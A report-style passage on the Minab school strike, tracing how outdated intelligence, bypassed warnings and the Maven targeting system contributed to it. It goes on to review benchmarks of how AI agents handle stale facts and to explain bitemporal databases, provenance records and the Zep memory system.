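The school appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites, so a simple internet search might have been enough to identify it. But MIDB did not contain publicly available information, and a reviewer who looked only there would not have seen the listings.

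### The bypassed warnings

CNN reported in July that, shortly before the war, senior military officials received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

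In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites two of the sources as saying that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. They said this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

If this is right, software had already flagged the intelligence as old, using only its date and no information about the school. The public accounts leave out how many targets had such a warning. Ignoring it would be hard to excuse if it was the only one among a thousand targets. But if nearly every target had one, commanders could not tell from the warnings which entries were wrong, and they had to either check the whole list or go ahead without checks.

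Checking the whole list might have been feasible. The US hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If each check took an analyst two hours, which is my guess, 50 analysts could have finished in a working week. Commanders may have had military reasons not to wait, but they could have had analysts check some entries first, such as buildings close to homes or entries with no new supporting evidence in ten years.

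Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that the law requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Officials who have read a warning that their information is years old will find it harder to argue that checking again was not feasible.

### The strike and the unpublished report

The governor of Hormozgan province told an Iranian news agency that the missiles struck about an hour after the US and Israel began their attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter critical of the Trump administration that summarises a Bloomberg investigation. CNN had judged in March that missile fragments in Iranian state media photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk. According to KSL's *US strike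 likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from the school rather than the base next door.

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. In March, Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) put civilian deaths at 165 or more. Bloomberg's investigation counted at least 123 children, 45 fewer than state media reported, but its count is a minimum, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

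After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. According to Cohen's sources, analysts completed both within a week in this case, and the results indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, DIA usually reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. A US official told CNN that a formal investigation had replaced the third stage because the case called for investigators from outside the organisations involved. Another of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

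The sources also said that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used those findings to look for other outdated entries in the target database. If one entry was ten years out of date, others of the same age may be too.

The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. The US official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved many people, so they needed further examination. In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). President Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that any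 report could be conclusive.

According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. News coverage in the month after the elections showed no sign of the report's release.

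### What part AI played

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data in one program for planning strikes. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarise documents. According to Albergotti, it can cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

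Many people suspected AI as soon as they heard about the school, but Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed humans. They said analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. A press report that Human Rights Watch summarised in March also described a chain of human decisions, in which Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays a slightly different explanation, in which language models were not at fault either, and the cause was an old database entry combined with a very fast, software-supported process that had too little human review.

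In September Bloomberg published its investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan, the investigators found four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, also lists outdated data and satellite images alongside the use of Maven.

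The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The error dates from years before the war, when people failed to correct the entry. Over-reliance on AI would help explain why nobody caught the error in 2026. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, had warned in Albergotti's article of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

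Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more information than human analysts. I think this depends on what information it receives. A model might well find the school if it searches Iranian websites. But if it summarises the military's own documents, its input would list the building as part of a naval base and include no evidence to the contrary.

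It is less clear how the school got onto the list for the first day. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on the target list that Central Command had built up over decades, and said that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list. Both accounts could be accurate if Maven drew up the first day's list from the older one. In that case, people made the original error and software helped select the school from thousands of entries.

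The speed of the campaign probably mattered regardless of how the school was chosen. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

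In 1999 Hamre counted one building that analysts had misidentified while preparing about 900 targets. At the same rate, 13,000 targets would include about 14 misidentified buildings. One case can't establish a rate, so the true number in Iran could be much lower or higher. Hamre's count may also have been too low. The embassy bombing came to light within hours because the building belonged to China. If the officer had picked an empty office, perhaps nobody would have reported the mistake.

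Tenet had described the embassy bombing as an intelligence error. Hamre disagreed, because the Defense Department had dropped the bombs and was responsible for the procedures that failed to catch the error. By that reasoning, the military cannot pass responsibility for Minab to the people who maintained the database or the company that made the software.

### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information, which might have revealed the school in Minab. It has also strengthened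 its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address several of the reported failures, but the summary includes no test results. A useful test would mix old entries for buildings that are now schools or clinics with entries that are still correct, and count how many of each the new version flags. The number of correct entries flagged matters as much as the number of outdated ones, because if Maven flags half of all valid targets, commanders in a hurry may bypass its flags as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings.

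Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. The restriction is sensible, because software that could rewrite official records might spread its own mistakes to every system that uses them. But a correct finding in Maven can therefore end up like the analyst's note of 2019. Suppose Maven flags a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, and a commander removes it from that night's targets. Unless somebody also corrects the database entry, a planner who opens it next year in one of the hundreds of other connected systems will still find a barracks listed, and may never see the flag.

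## How AI agents handle outdated information in tests

Maven's new checks look for old entries in military databases. An AI agent can pick up outdated facts from databases or several other sources, and the date tends to get lost in each.

| Source of the old fact | Example | Why the date gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The name of a former chief executive | The model learns from texts written over many years and stores no date with each fact |
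| Retrieved documents | A 2019 form listing Orrin Valve's owners | Search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question |
| Agent memory | The note "registered office Mill Lane" | The agent shortens a whole session to one line |
| Earlier tool results | A stock level from this morning | Nothing in the text shows how many hours have passed |
| Messages from other agents | "Orrin's address is confirmed" | The message contains the conclusion but not the time of the check |

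Training is the hardest source of outdated information to inspect. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) explains that models retain contradictory versions of facts that changed over time. A model given a current document may still use an outdated version. One earlier study found that models accept corrections to changing facts less readily than corrections to fixed ones, and another found the opposite. At a small firm like Orrin, though, an agent relies on documents, notes and tools, and most of the tests concern those.

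### Old pages in the search results

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly versions of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, then asked three open models 10,000 questions about them. The prompt included the current date, the date of each page's last edit, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

In one experiment, three models were given seven passages, one containing the right answer and six on similar subjects that didn't help. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. When an outdated passage replaced one of the unhelpful ones, it answered 79.8% correctly and 15.9% wrongly. The two smaller models' share of wrong answers rose from 5% or 6% to about 21%.

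The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first (86% correct) than with the oldest first (73%), while Qwen2.5 7B did better with the oldest first (60%) than with the newest first (38%). Sorting passages by date could therefore help one model and harm another.

A search engine can rank old pages lower, but this can also push the current page out of the top results. Without an adjustment for age, the top five results included the current page for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With the adjustment, those figures fell to 70% and 50%. The newest passage may also lack the answer, so *FRESCO* (2026), a test of programs that reorder search results, includes passages that are up to date but uninformative.

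When the search found only the outdated page, the models tended to give a confident wrong answer. They were more willing to admit uncertainty when the search found neither version. The manufacturer's agent can likewise find only outdated records of Ruth Calder, all of which still name her as Orrin's director.

### Two versions of one fact in memory

The models in HoH date from 2024, and more recent work has concentrated on agent memory. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts about people and organisations that changed between 2010 and 2020. The memory holds one sentence for each version of a fact, and the question asks for the current version. If the memory contains two teams for the cyclist Peter Sagan, both sentences match a question about his team roughly equally well. Ordinary similarity search ranked an old version first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

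Moving the newer of the top two results to first place put the current version first for 93% of questions, but only one of the two models that answered from the results improved. GLM-4.6 went from 61% right to 68%, while Qwen2.5 14B fell from 56% to 33%. To find out why Qwen2.5 got worse, Murshed compared two memory systems that always returned the same first result. Qwen2.5 got 98% right with the system that had overwritten older versions and 33% with the one that had kept them, so the old sentences further down the list were causing the errors.

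Showing the year beside each sentence almost removed the problem. Qwen2.5 then got 98% right with either system, and 96% with ordinary similarity search. Dates helped less in HoH, possibly because they showed when someone had last edited a page, while Murshed's dates showed when the fact was true. HoH also used longer passages.

A memory system can overwrite an old fact only if it recognises the new sentence as a version of the same fact, which is a record linkage problem. When later sentences used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a system that looked for exact full names put the current fact first for 17% of questions, down from 97%. Matching names approximately in both the stored sentences and the question raised this to 83%.

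Existing products can also fail to use the corrections they record. The memory system Graphiti marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search did not take the marks into account. When Murshed changed the search to use them, correct answers rose from 59% to 89%.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single outdated statement affects a model's accuracy. The researchers used the conflict task from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). The task consists of numbered statements, and when two conflict, the higher-numbered one is current. For each of 74 questions, the researchers gave models four statements, including the one with the current answer. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered every question correctly when the other three statements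 were unrelated. When the researchers swapped one of those three for the outdated version, the models' scores fell to 45% and 88% respectively, although the prompt explained the numbering. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

The benchmark's updates are invented, so the old answer is often the true one. In one case, the early statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the later one is that Thomas Kyd did. Some errors may therefore come from what the models learned in training rather than from trouble with dates.

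### Notes that an agent writes for itself

*LongMemEval* (2024), a test of chat assistants, includes questions about details of a user's life that changed between conversations. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) gave 78 of these questions to GPT-5.4. The model answered 92% correctly when its input included the relevant conversations, and 77% when it had to rely on notes of up to 300 characters, which it rewrote after each conversation.

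Some of these errors came from missing facts rather than outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information, because its notes no longer contained the answer. In a smaller test of 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to 48. Giving it 24 times more room for notes didn't help. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on invented examples, and its score on the real questions rose from 7 out of 78 to 13. That score is still poor, and the gain comes from only one training run.

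LongMemEval's scores may also overstate how well agents handle outdated information when they have to act on it. Its grading instructions, which *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reproduces, allow an answer to repeat the old information as long as it also gives the new. A person can cope with a reply that mentions both Leeds and Bradford, but an agent sending a letter has to choose one address.

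### Changes that nobody states outright

People rarely announce that an earlier remark no longer applies. A user who lives in Seattle may simply mention setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios of this kind and asked three questions about each. In half of them, the new remark is about the same detail as the old one. In the other half it affects the old detail indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best:

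| Type of question | Same detail | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that wrongly assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| A request for a plan that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55%. The second row matters most for an agent that takes instructions, because people make requests based on outdated beliefs. An employee who asks the manufacturer's agent to "send the renewal to Ruth Calder at Orrin" has assumed that Calder still works there. A model that would answer correctly if asked directly where she works may still send the letter.

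GPT-5.4 scored 92% in Patel's test but only 16% in this one. The histories in this test were much longer, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant might ask whether they have moved.

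Chao and colleagues got better results by updating memory as soon as new information arrived. Their prototype looks for older memories that the new information might affect and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or unknown. Using GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score from 9% to 68% but still failed most of the planning requests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research in which agents that recalled a user's earlier correction still violated it most of the time.

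Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help agents handle outdated information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84% on 50 LongMemEval questions without its reasoning mode and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping an explicit record of the current state did help.

### An old fact with a new date

Dates help only if they are correct. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and a stored note that put it in Room A. The three larger models almost always ignored the note when it was plainly old. When the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed the note in every case.

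This model's ability to read dates correctly contributed to the problem. The effect appeared as soon as the note was dated one day later than the calendar. Preferring the newer of two records is reasonable, so the problem was mostly the date. Orrin's ownership entry could cause the same mistake because it has a recent review date but old evidence. An agent that compares review dates would prefer it to an accurate ownership record last reviewed in October.

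Labels identifying the source of each item also protected the larger models. Resolving the conflict before the information reached the model was the most reliable remedy and brought all four models close to a perfect score, but it requires another part of the system to identify which value is current.

### Which notes an agent chooses to check

An agent with a link to the evidence behind each note still has to decide which links to open. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes from earlier work and let them look up the records behind two of them. One note ruled out a tempting option, but a newer record showed that the objection no longer applied. In one version, the note warned against a cheap supplier because of unreliable deliveries, but two later quarters of delivery data had cleared the supplier.

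The six models in the main runs, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, followed the outdated warning in about three-quarters of the runs, usually because they had used their two look-ups on other notes. In the first two experiments, models opened the right record 69 times and followed the correction each time. When Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two look-ups with the record behind the warning, decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten further models, most from other companies, showed the same pattern.

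Adding the date of the latest source record to each note, which the models had to interpret for themselves, did not clearly change what they checked. A one-sentence rule telling them to prefer notes that state a limit on one of their options did change what they checked, and it improved decisions by 89 percentage points.

The test is harder than many real tasks because it allows only two look-ups. When models could open four of the six records, they chose the right one 89% of the time. But an agent that works through thousands of suppliers can't open every source either, and it can easily leave a note unchecked if the note reads like a settled decision.

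### Checking again after a pause

A tool result can become outdated during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up, time passes, and the user asks another question. The 76 scenarios range from stock prices to published regulations. At least five people judged whether the agent should repeat the lookup or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept only cases where the judges were confident.

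The score is the average of how often a model looked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always or never looks again scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, both when another check was useful and when it was needless. Models also repeated the check more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models included a timestamp in less than 4% of cases.

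A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed example rules helped some reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, but hardly helped most others. Training on people's choices greatly improved every model tested, though none had more than 8 billion parameters.

Newer models are better than older ones at noticing that they need the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents on conversations that a user returned to after a break. The agents checked a clock in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt left out the date, but in only 30 of 168 when it included the date, which avoided many needless calls. Checking a clock is easier than deciding whether a supplier's address needs to be checked again, so this result doesn't mean that the larger problem of outdated records is solved.

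### The gap between the check and the action

A fact can also change after the agent has checked it and before it acts. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a set of 66 user tasks to study it in AI agents. They reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12% to 8% by combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge several steps into one.

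*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in a simulated workplace. In one task, the agent reads where a clinic session will take place, and the location changes while it fills in the appointment booking. In the other, it approves an insurance claim after the policy's payment limit has changed. Suppose a customer claims £900 with a £100 deductible. If the limit falls from £1,000 to £600 before approval, the right payment drops from £800 to £600. The original page always stayed available, so the agent could have looked again. The table gives the number of tasks each model completed correctly.

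| Model and task | No extra information | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, insurance | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder in the clinic task hardly helped, even though it told the agent what to verify and gave it a link. Displaying the new location worked nearly every time. In the insurance task, Opus 5 looked again without help. This may be because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. Such wording can't be enough for every model, since Sonnet 5 completed only one claim in an insurance task without extra information.

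The samples are small. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the clinic result was statistically significant, but the gain for Sonnet 5 was not.

Agents can also misjudge the results of their own actions. If a payment to Orrin goes through but the bank's system returns an error, an agent that tries again will pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a small program that checks whether the first attempt succeeded before allowing another. The program improved reliability without any change to the model.

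### When agents share a record

There is less evidence on outdated information that passes between agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined problems reported by developers. The most frequent problems in memory and state management were lost context, with 42 reports, and agents working from different versions of the same information, with 36. These counts don't measure how often agents fail.

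In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and the system kept whichever version arrived last. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. Keeping only the last version makes some loss almost certain, but a simple shared file works the same way. If one agent saves Orrin's new address, and another then saves a whole supplier record that it read before the change, the old address comes back with a newer recording date.

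Agents can also go back by themselves to an earlier state of their work after the system cuts off part of the conversation. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,642 multi-agent runs, 2.8% of which showed this behaviour.

### Forgetting facts that still hold

A memory system that removes old facts can also remove true ones. Murshed tested a method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, the system answered 98% of questions correctly. When Qwen2.5 14B made them, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new fact didn't mention, and for 13% of the test facts, no version appeared in the results.

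Some facts also have several correct values at once. If Orrin appoints a second director, a memory with room for only one will drop the first, who is still in office. In a larger version of the test that included such facts, a system with one slot per fact kept 89% of the values that were valid at the same time, while a system that stored everything and favoured recent entries in its search kept 94%.

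*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 was delivering files and the destination for one of them changed without notice. Two tasks later, the agent checked the source, updated the directory and kept five other details that were still valid. It then delivered that file five more times without looking up the destination again. This one illustrative case shows only that a current model can correct an outdated record while keeping valid ones and avoiding repeated lookups.

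*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) separately measures how often a system allows actions that are no longer valid and how often it allows valid ones. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments measures what happens when an agent takes consequential actions based on records of real people or companies. Murshed used real people and organisations, but the models only answered questions about them. The agents in EnvOS did make bookings and approve payments, but for invented patients and policyholders. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) names money transfers, changes to personal messages and deleted user records as the actions at stake when an agent relies on an old belief. A wrong answer in a test harms no one, and researchers know the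 right one immediately, whereas the manufacturer might learn of a misdirected notice only when Orrin denies receiving it.

Most tests also put the new fact somewhere the agent can find it. They measure whether an agent prefers or looks for newer evidence, but reveal little about whether it would doubt an old fact that nothing contradicts, such as Calder's directorship. The tests also rarely combine outdated facts with false matches. Murshed's shortened names are the closest example, but the questions always give the full name.

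StaleBench also has an unrealistic share of outdated facts. Every fact in it changes, whereas only 2.34% of UK companies in Moody's data changed ultimate ownership in about three years. An agent with ownership records of that age for 1,000 suppliers might correctly doubt 90% of the outdated records and wrongly doubt 10% of the rest. It would catch about 21 of the 23 changes but also send staff to check 98 suppliers whose ownership had not changed. A test made up entirely of changed facts would give this agent a score of 90% without measuring the needless checks.

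## Recording when a fact was observed and where it came from

To check only its oldest ownership records, an agent has to know how old each one is. Most business databases can't show this, because they store one value per field and overwrite it when someone enters a new one. Database researchers found a solution decades ago, and some memory systems now sold for AI agents use it.

### Two periods for every fact

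A bitemporal database records two periods for each fact. The valid period is when the fact held in the world. The second period is when the database treated that version of the fact as correct, from the date it was recorded until a new version arrived. The old version stays in the table with an end date.

In 1985, Snodgrass and Ahn distinguished between when a fact is true and when a database records it, but SQL, the language most databases use for queries, did not support both until the SQL:2011 standard. Its standards committees received a proposal in 1995 and abandoned it in 2001, and a second attempt began in 2008. Programmers can now declare a valid period for a table (when each fact is true) and let the database fill in the recording times automatically, which makes it hard to backdate an entry. Most applications still make little use of these features, according to *A Graph-Native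 Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026).

Suppose Ruth Calder leaves Orrin Valve on 26 November 2026 and her successor is Mikkel Brandt. Orrin has until 10 December to report her departure, but it files on 18 December and gives the wrong date, 30 November. It files a correction on 8 January 2027. If the manufacturer enters each filing on the day Orrin files it, its table ends up with five rows. Each period includes its start date but not its end date.

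| Row | Director | In office from | In office until | In database from | In database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calder | 3 March 2014 | Open | 6 January 2020 | 18 December 2026 |
| 2 | Calder | 3 March 2014 | 30 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| 3 | Calder | 3 March 2014 | 26 November 2026 | 8 January 2027 | Open |
| 4 | Brandt | 30 November 2026 | Open | 18 December 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
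| 5 | Brandt | 26 November 2026 | Open | 8 January 2027 | Open |

On 11 January 2027 a manager asks who the director is today. The software first finds the rows that the database treats as correct on that day, which are rows 3 and 5. Only row 5 has a term of office that includes 11 January, so the answer is Brandt.

The manager then asks why the agent sent a contract renewal to Calder on 4 December. The software runs the same search with 4 December as the date for both periods. Row 1, which lists Calder, was the only row in the database then, so the agent used the name on file. A database with only current values would show Brandt in office since 26 November, and the agent would seem to have ignored that record.

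The two dates in a search can also differ. Suppose Calder signed an order on 28 November. An employee who checked her authority on 20 December would have found row 2 and concluded that she was still the director when she signed. The same check on 11 January would have shown that she had already left by 28 November.

### Dates that need their own columns

A bitemporal table has no column for the date of the supplier form behind Orrin's ownership entry, or for the date an employee ticked "reviewed, no change". If the tick also re-saves the row, the database creates a new version dated 27 November 2026. Software that sorts by recording date will then put the form's seven-year-old statement above an email, filed in 2022, about the sale.

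The observation date and the review date therefore need separate columns, and only new evidence should change the observation date. If the employee only looks at the screen and ticks the box, the review date moves to 2026 and the observation date stays in 2019. If the employee rings Orrin and asks who owns it, both dates move to 2026, and in this example the recorded owner changes too. Under this rule, the reported reviews of the Minab school's entry would not have changed its observation date unless they brought in new evidence.

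Other dates can also be mistaken for evidence of when a fact was true. The agent memory in *ElephantBroker* (2026) scores how recent a fact is by when the agent last used it, so that useful facts don't lose rank as they age. If an agent wrote to Mill Lane every month, the Leeds address would keep scoring as recent. The system also records an old fact as ending when its replacement enters the memory. If it first learned of Orrin's sale in December 2026, it would list the Calder family as owners until then, five years too long. *Time and Space* (2026) points out about an earlier design that a timestamp describes the stored note, not the period in which the fact was true.

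### Following a fact back to its evidence

To find an observation date, software has to know which evidence a fact came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for this kind of history. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines these terms, among others:

- An **entity** is any thing with some fixed features, such as a file, a car or an idea. This is much broader than the person, organisation or place that a record describes. Orrin, its supplier form and a row in a database are all PROV entities.
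- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents, and one agent can act on behalf of another.
- A **derivation** turns one entity into another, updates it, or builds a new entity from it.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the ownership entry on 4 December and saves a note about it. The history of that note looks like this:

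| PROV entity | Activity that produced it | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier form | Signing, 18 November 2019 | Ruth Calder | None |
| Database row | Data entry, 6 January 2020 | A clerk | Supplier form |
| Note in agent memory | Summarising, 4 December 2026 | The AI agent, on behalf of the manufacturer | Database row |

The note is new, but its chain of derivations leads back to the form, so its observation date is 18 November 2019. If the agent combines several records in one note, each fact needs its own chain.

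An activity can use something without its result being derived from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, an agent might open ten records and rely on only one. Software can easily log all ten, but working out which of them influenced a sentence that a language model wrote is harder. A log that treats every opened record as a source will be complete, but it won't be very informative about which records the agent relied on.

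Stored derivations can also show when records agree only because they share a source. Several US government systems listed Rahinah Ibrahim, but their entries all came from one wrongly completed form. In 1999, reviewers checked the coordinates of the Belgrade target against a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target. If those systems had stored derivations, software could have counted the matching records in each case as a single source, though it still couldn't have detected that the form or the coordinates were wrong. Software can also follow derivation links forwards from a fact to find the decisions that relied on it.

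### What to send the agent with each fact

A full history would take up a lot of the model's input, and most of it wouldn't affect the decision. Five fields cover the failures described so far. The examples are Orrin's ownership entry and the liquidation that led the agent to freeze Orrin's payment.

| Field | Ownership | Liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The Calder family owns all the shares | The company is in liquidation |
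| Source | Supplier form signed by Ruth Calder | Register of companies |
| Observation date | 18 November 2019 | 31 October 2026 |
| Valid period, if known | Unknown | Since 14 April 2026 |
| Confidence in the match | High, because the company number agrees | Low, because only part of the name agrees |

The agent has a different reason to question each entry. The ownership entry is about the right company but is seven years old. The liquidation entry is recent and probably true of some company, but that may not be the company that sent the invoice.

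For this reason, confidence in the match and confidence that the fact still holds should be stored in separate fields. If an agent received only "confidence: 95%" for the liquidation, the figure could refer to either. The clinical record system in *ClinicalBench* (2026) stores a separate score for confidence in the timing of a fact, along with the fact's valid period and recording time.

The list omits the review date because a model that favours the latest date, as Hu and Ramachandran's largest one did, could mistake it for new evidence. Staff can still see it in the database. The five fields were chosen based on the failures, without an experiment comparing different sets of fields. Such an experiment would be worth running.

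### How Zep ends a fact

The best-known agent memory with two time axes is Zep, a commercial service built on an open-source program called Graphiti. It stores facts as a knowledge graph, in which people, companies and other things are points and each fact is a line between two of them. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how it processes a message:

1. It saves the original message with the time it was sent.
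2. A language model lists the people and things in the message, using the four previous messages as context. For each one, it decides whether the graph already contains it.
3. The model extracts facts about them and links each fact to the message.
4. It works out when each fact began or ended. If the message includes "two weeks ago", it counts back from the time of the message.
5. It compares each new fact with similar stored ones. If two contradict each other and overlap in time, Zep ends the old fact on the date the new one began.

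Suppose an employee writes on 18 December that Mikkel Brandt took over from Ruth Calder as director on 26 November. Zep records that Brandt's directorship began on 26 November and that Calder's ended the same day. It also records when each fact entered the memory and when Zep marked it as over. Zep keeps outdated facts, so the agent can still answer questions about last year.

Zep covers only some of the five fields. The text it gives the agent includes each fact's start and end dates, but the link to the original message stays in the graph, where software could look up the source and its date. In step 2, the published instructions have the model answer yes or no on whether two names refer to the same entity, so there is no match score to pass on.

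### Zep's results

Five Zep AI employees wrote the Zep paper and ran the tests themselves. In the first test, on 500 short conversations, an agent with Zep answered 94.8% of questions correctly, compared with 93.4% for MemGPT, an earlier memory system. But the model scored 94.4% when it was simply given the whole conversation. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is poor and that each conversation's 60 messages fit easily into a model's input.

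The second test, LongMemEval, used histories of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The only comparison was with a model that read the whole history, because the researchers couldn't get MemGPT to work on this test.

| Questions answered correctly | GPT-4o mini, full history | GPT-4o mini, Zep | GPT-4o, full history | GPT-4o, Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 55% | 64% | 60% | 71% |
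| Reasoning about time | 37% | 54% | 45% | 62% |
| Facts that changed | 77% | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Things the assistant had said | 82% | 75% | 95% | 80% |

Zep also cut the text that the model had to read to about 1,600 tokens and the response time with GPT-4o from 29 seconds to under three. The evidence that it helps with outdated facts is much weaker. The percentages in the third row are consistent with a set of 78 questions, the number that Patel used from the same benchmark. If the set was that size, GPT-4o answered four more questions correctly with Zep and GPT-4o mini answered two fewer, and either change could be due to chance. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may need help to understand Zep's dates.

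*ATANT v1.1* (2026) goes further and argues that Zep's own benchmarks don't score whether a system can tell current facts from past ones. This criticism seems too harsh for LongMemEval, which includes questions about changed facts, but fair for the first test.

### Tests by other researchers

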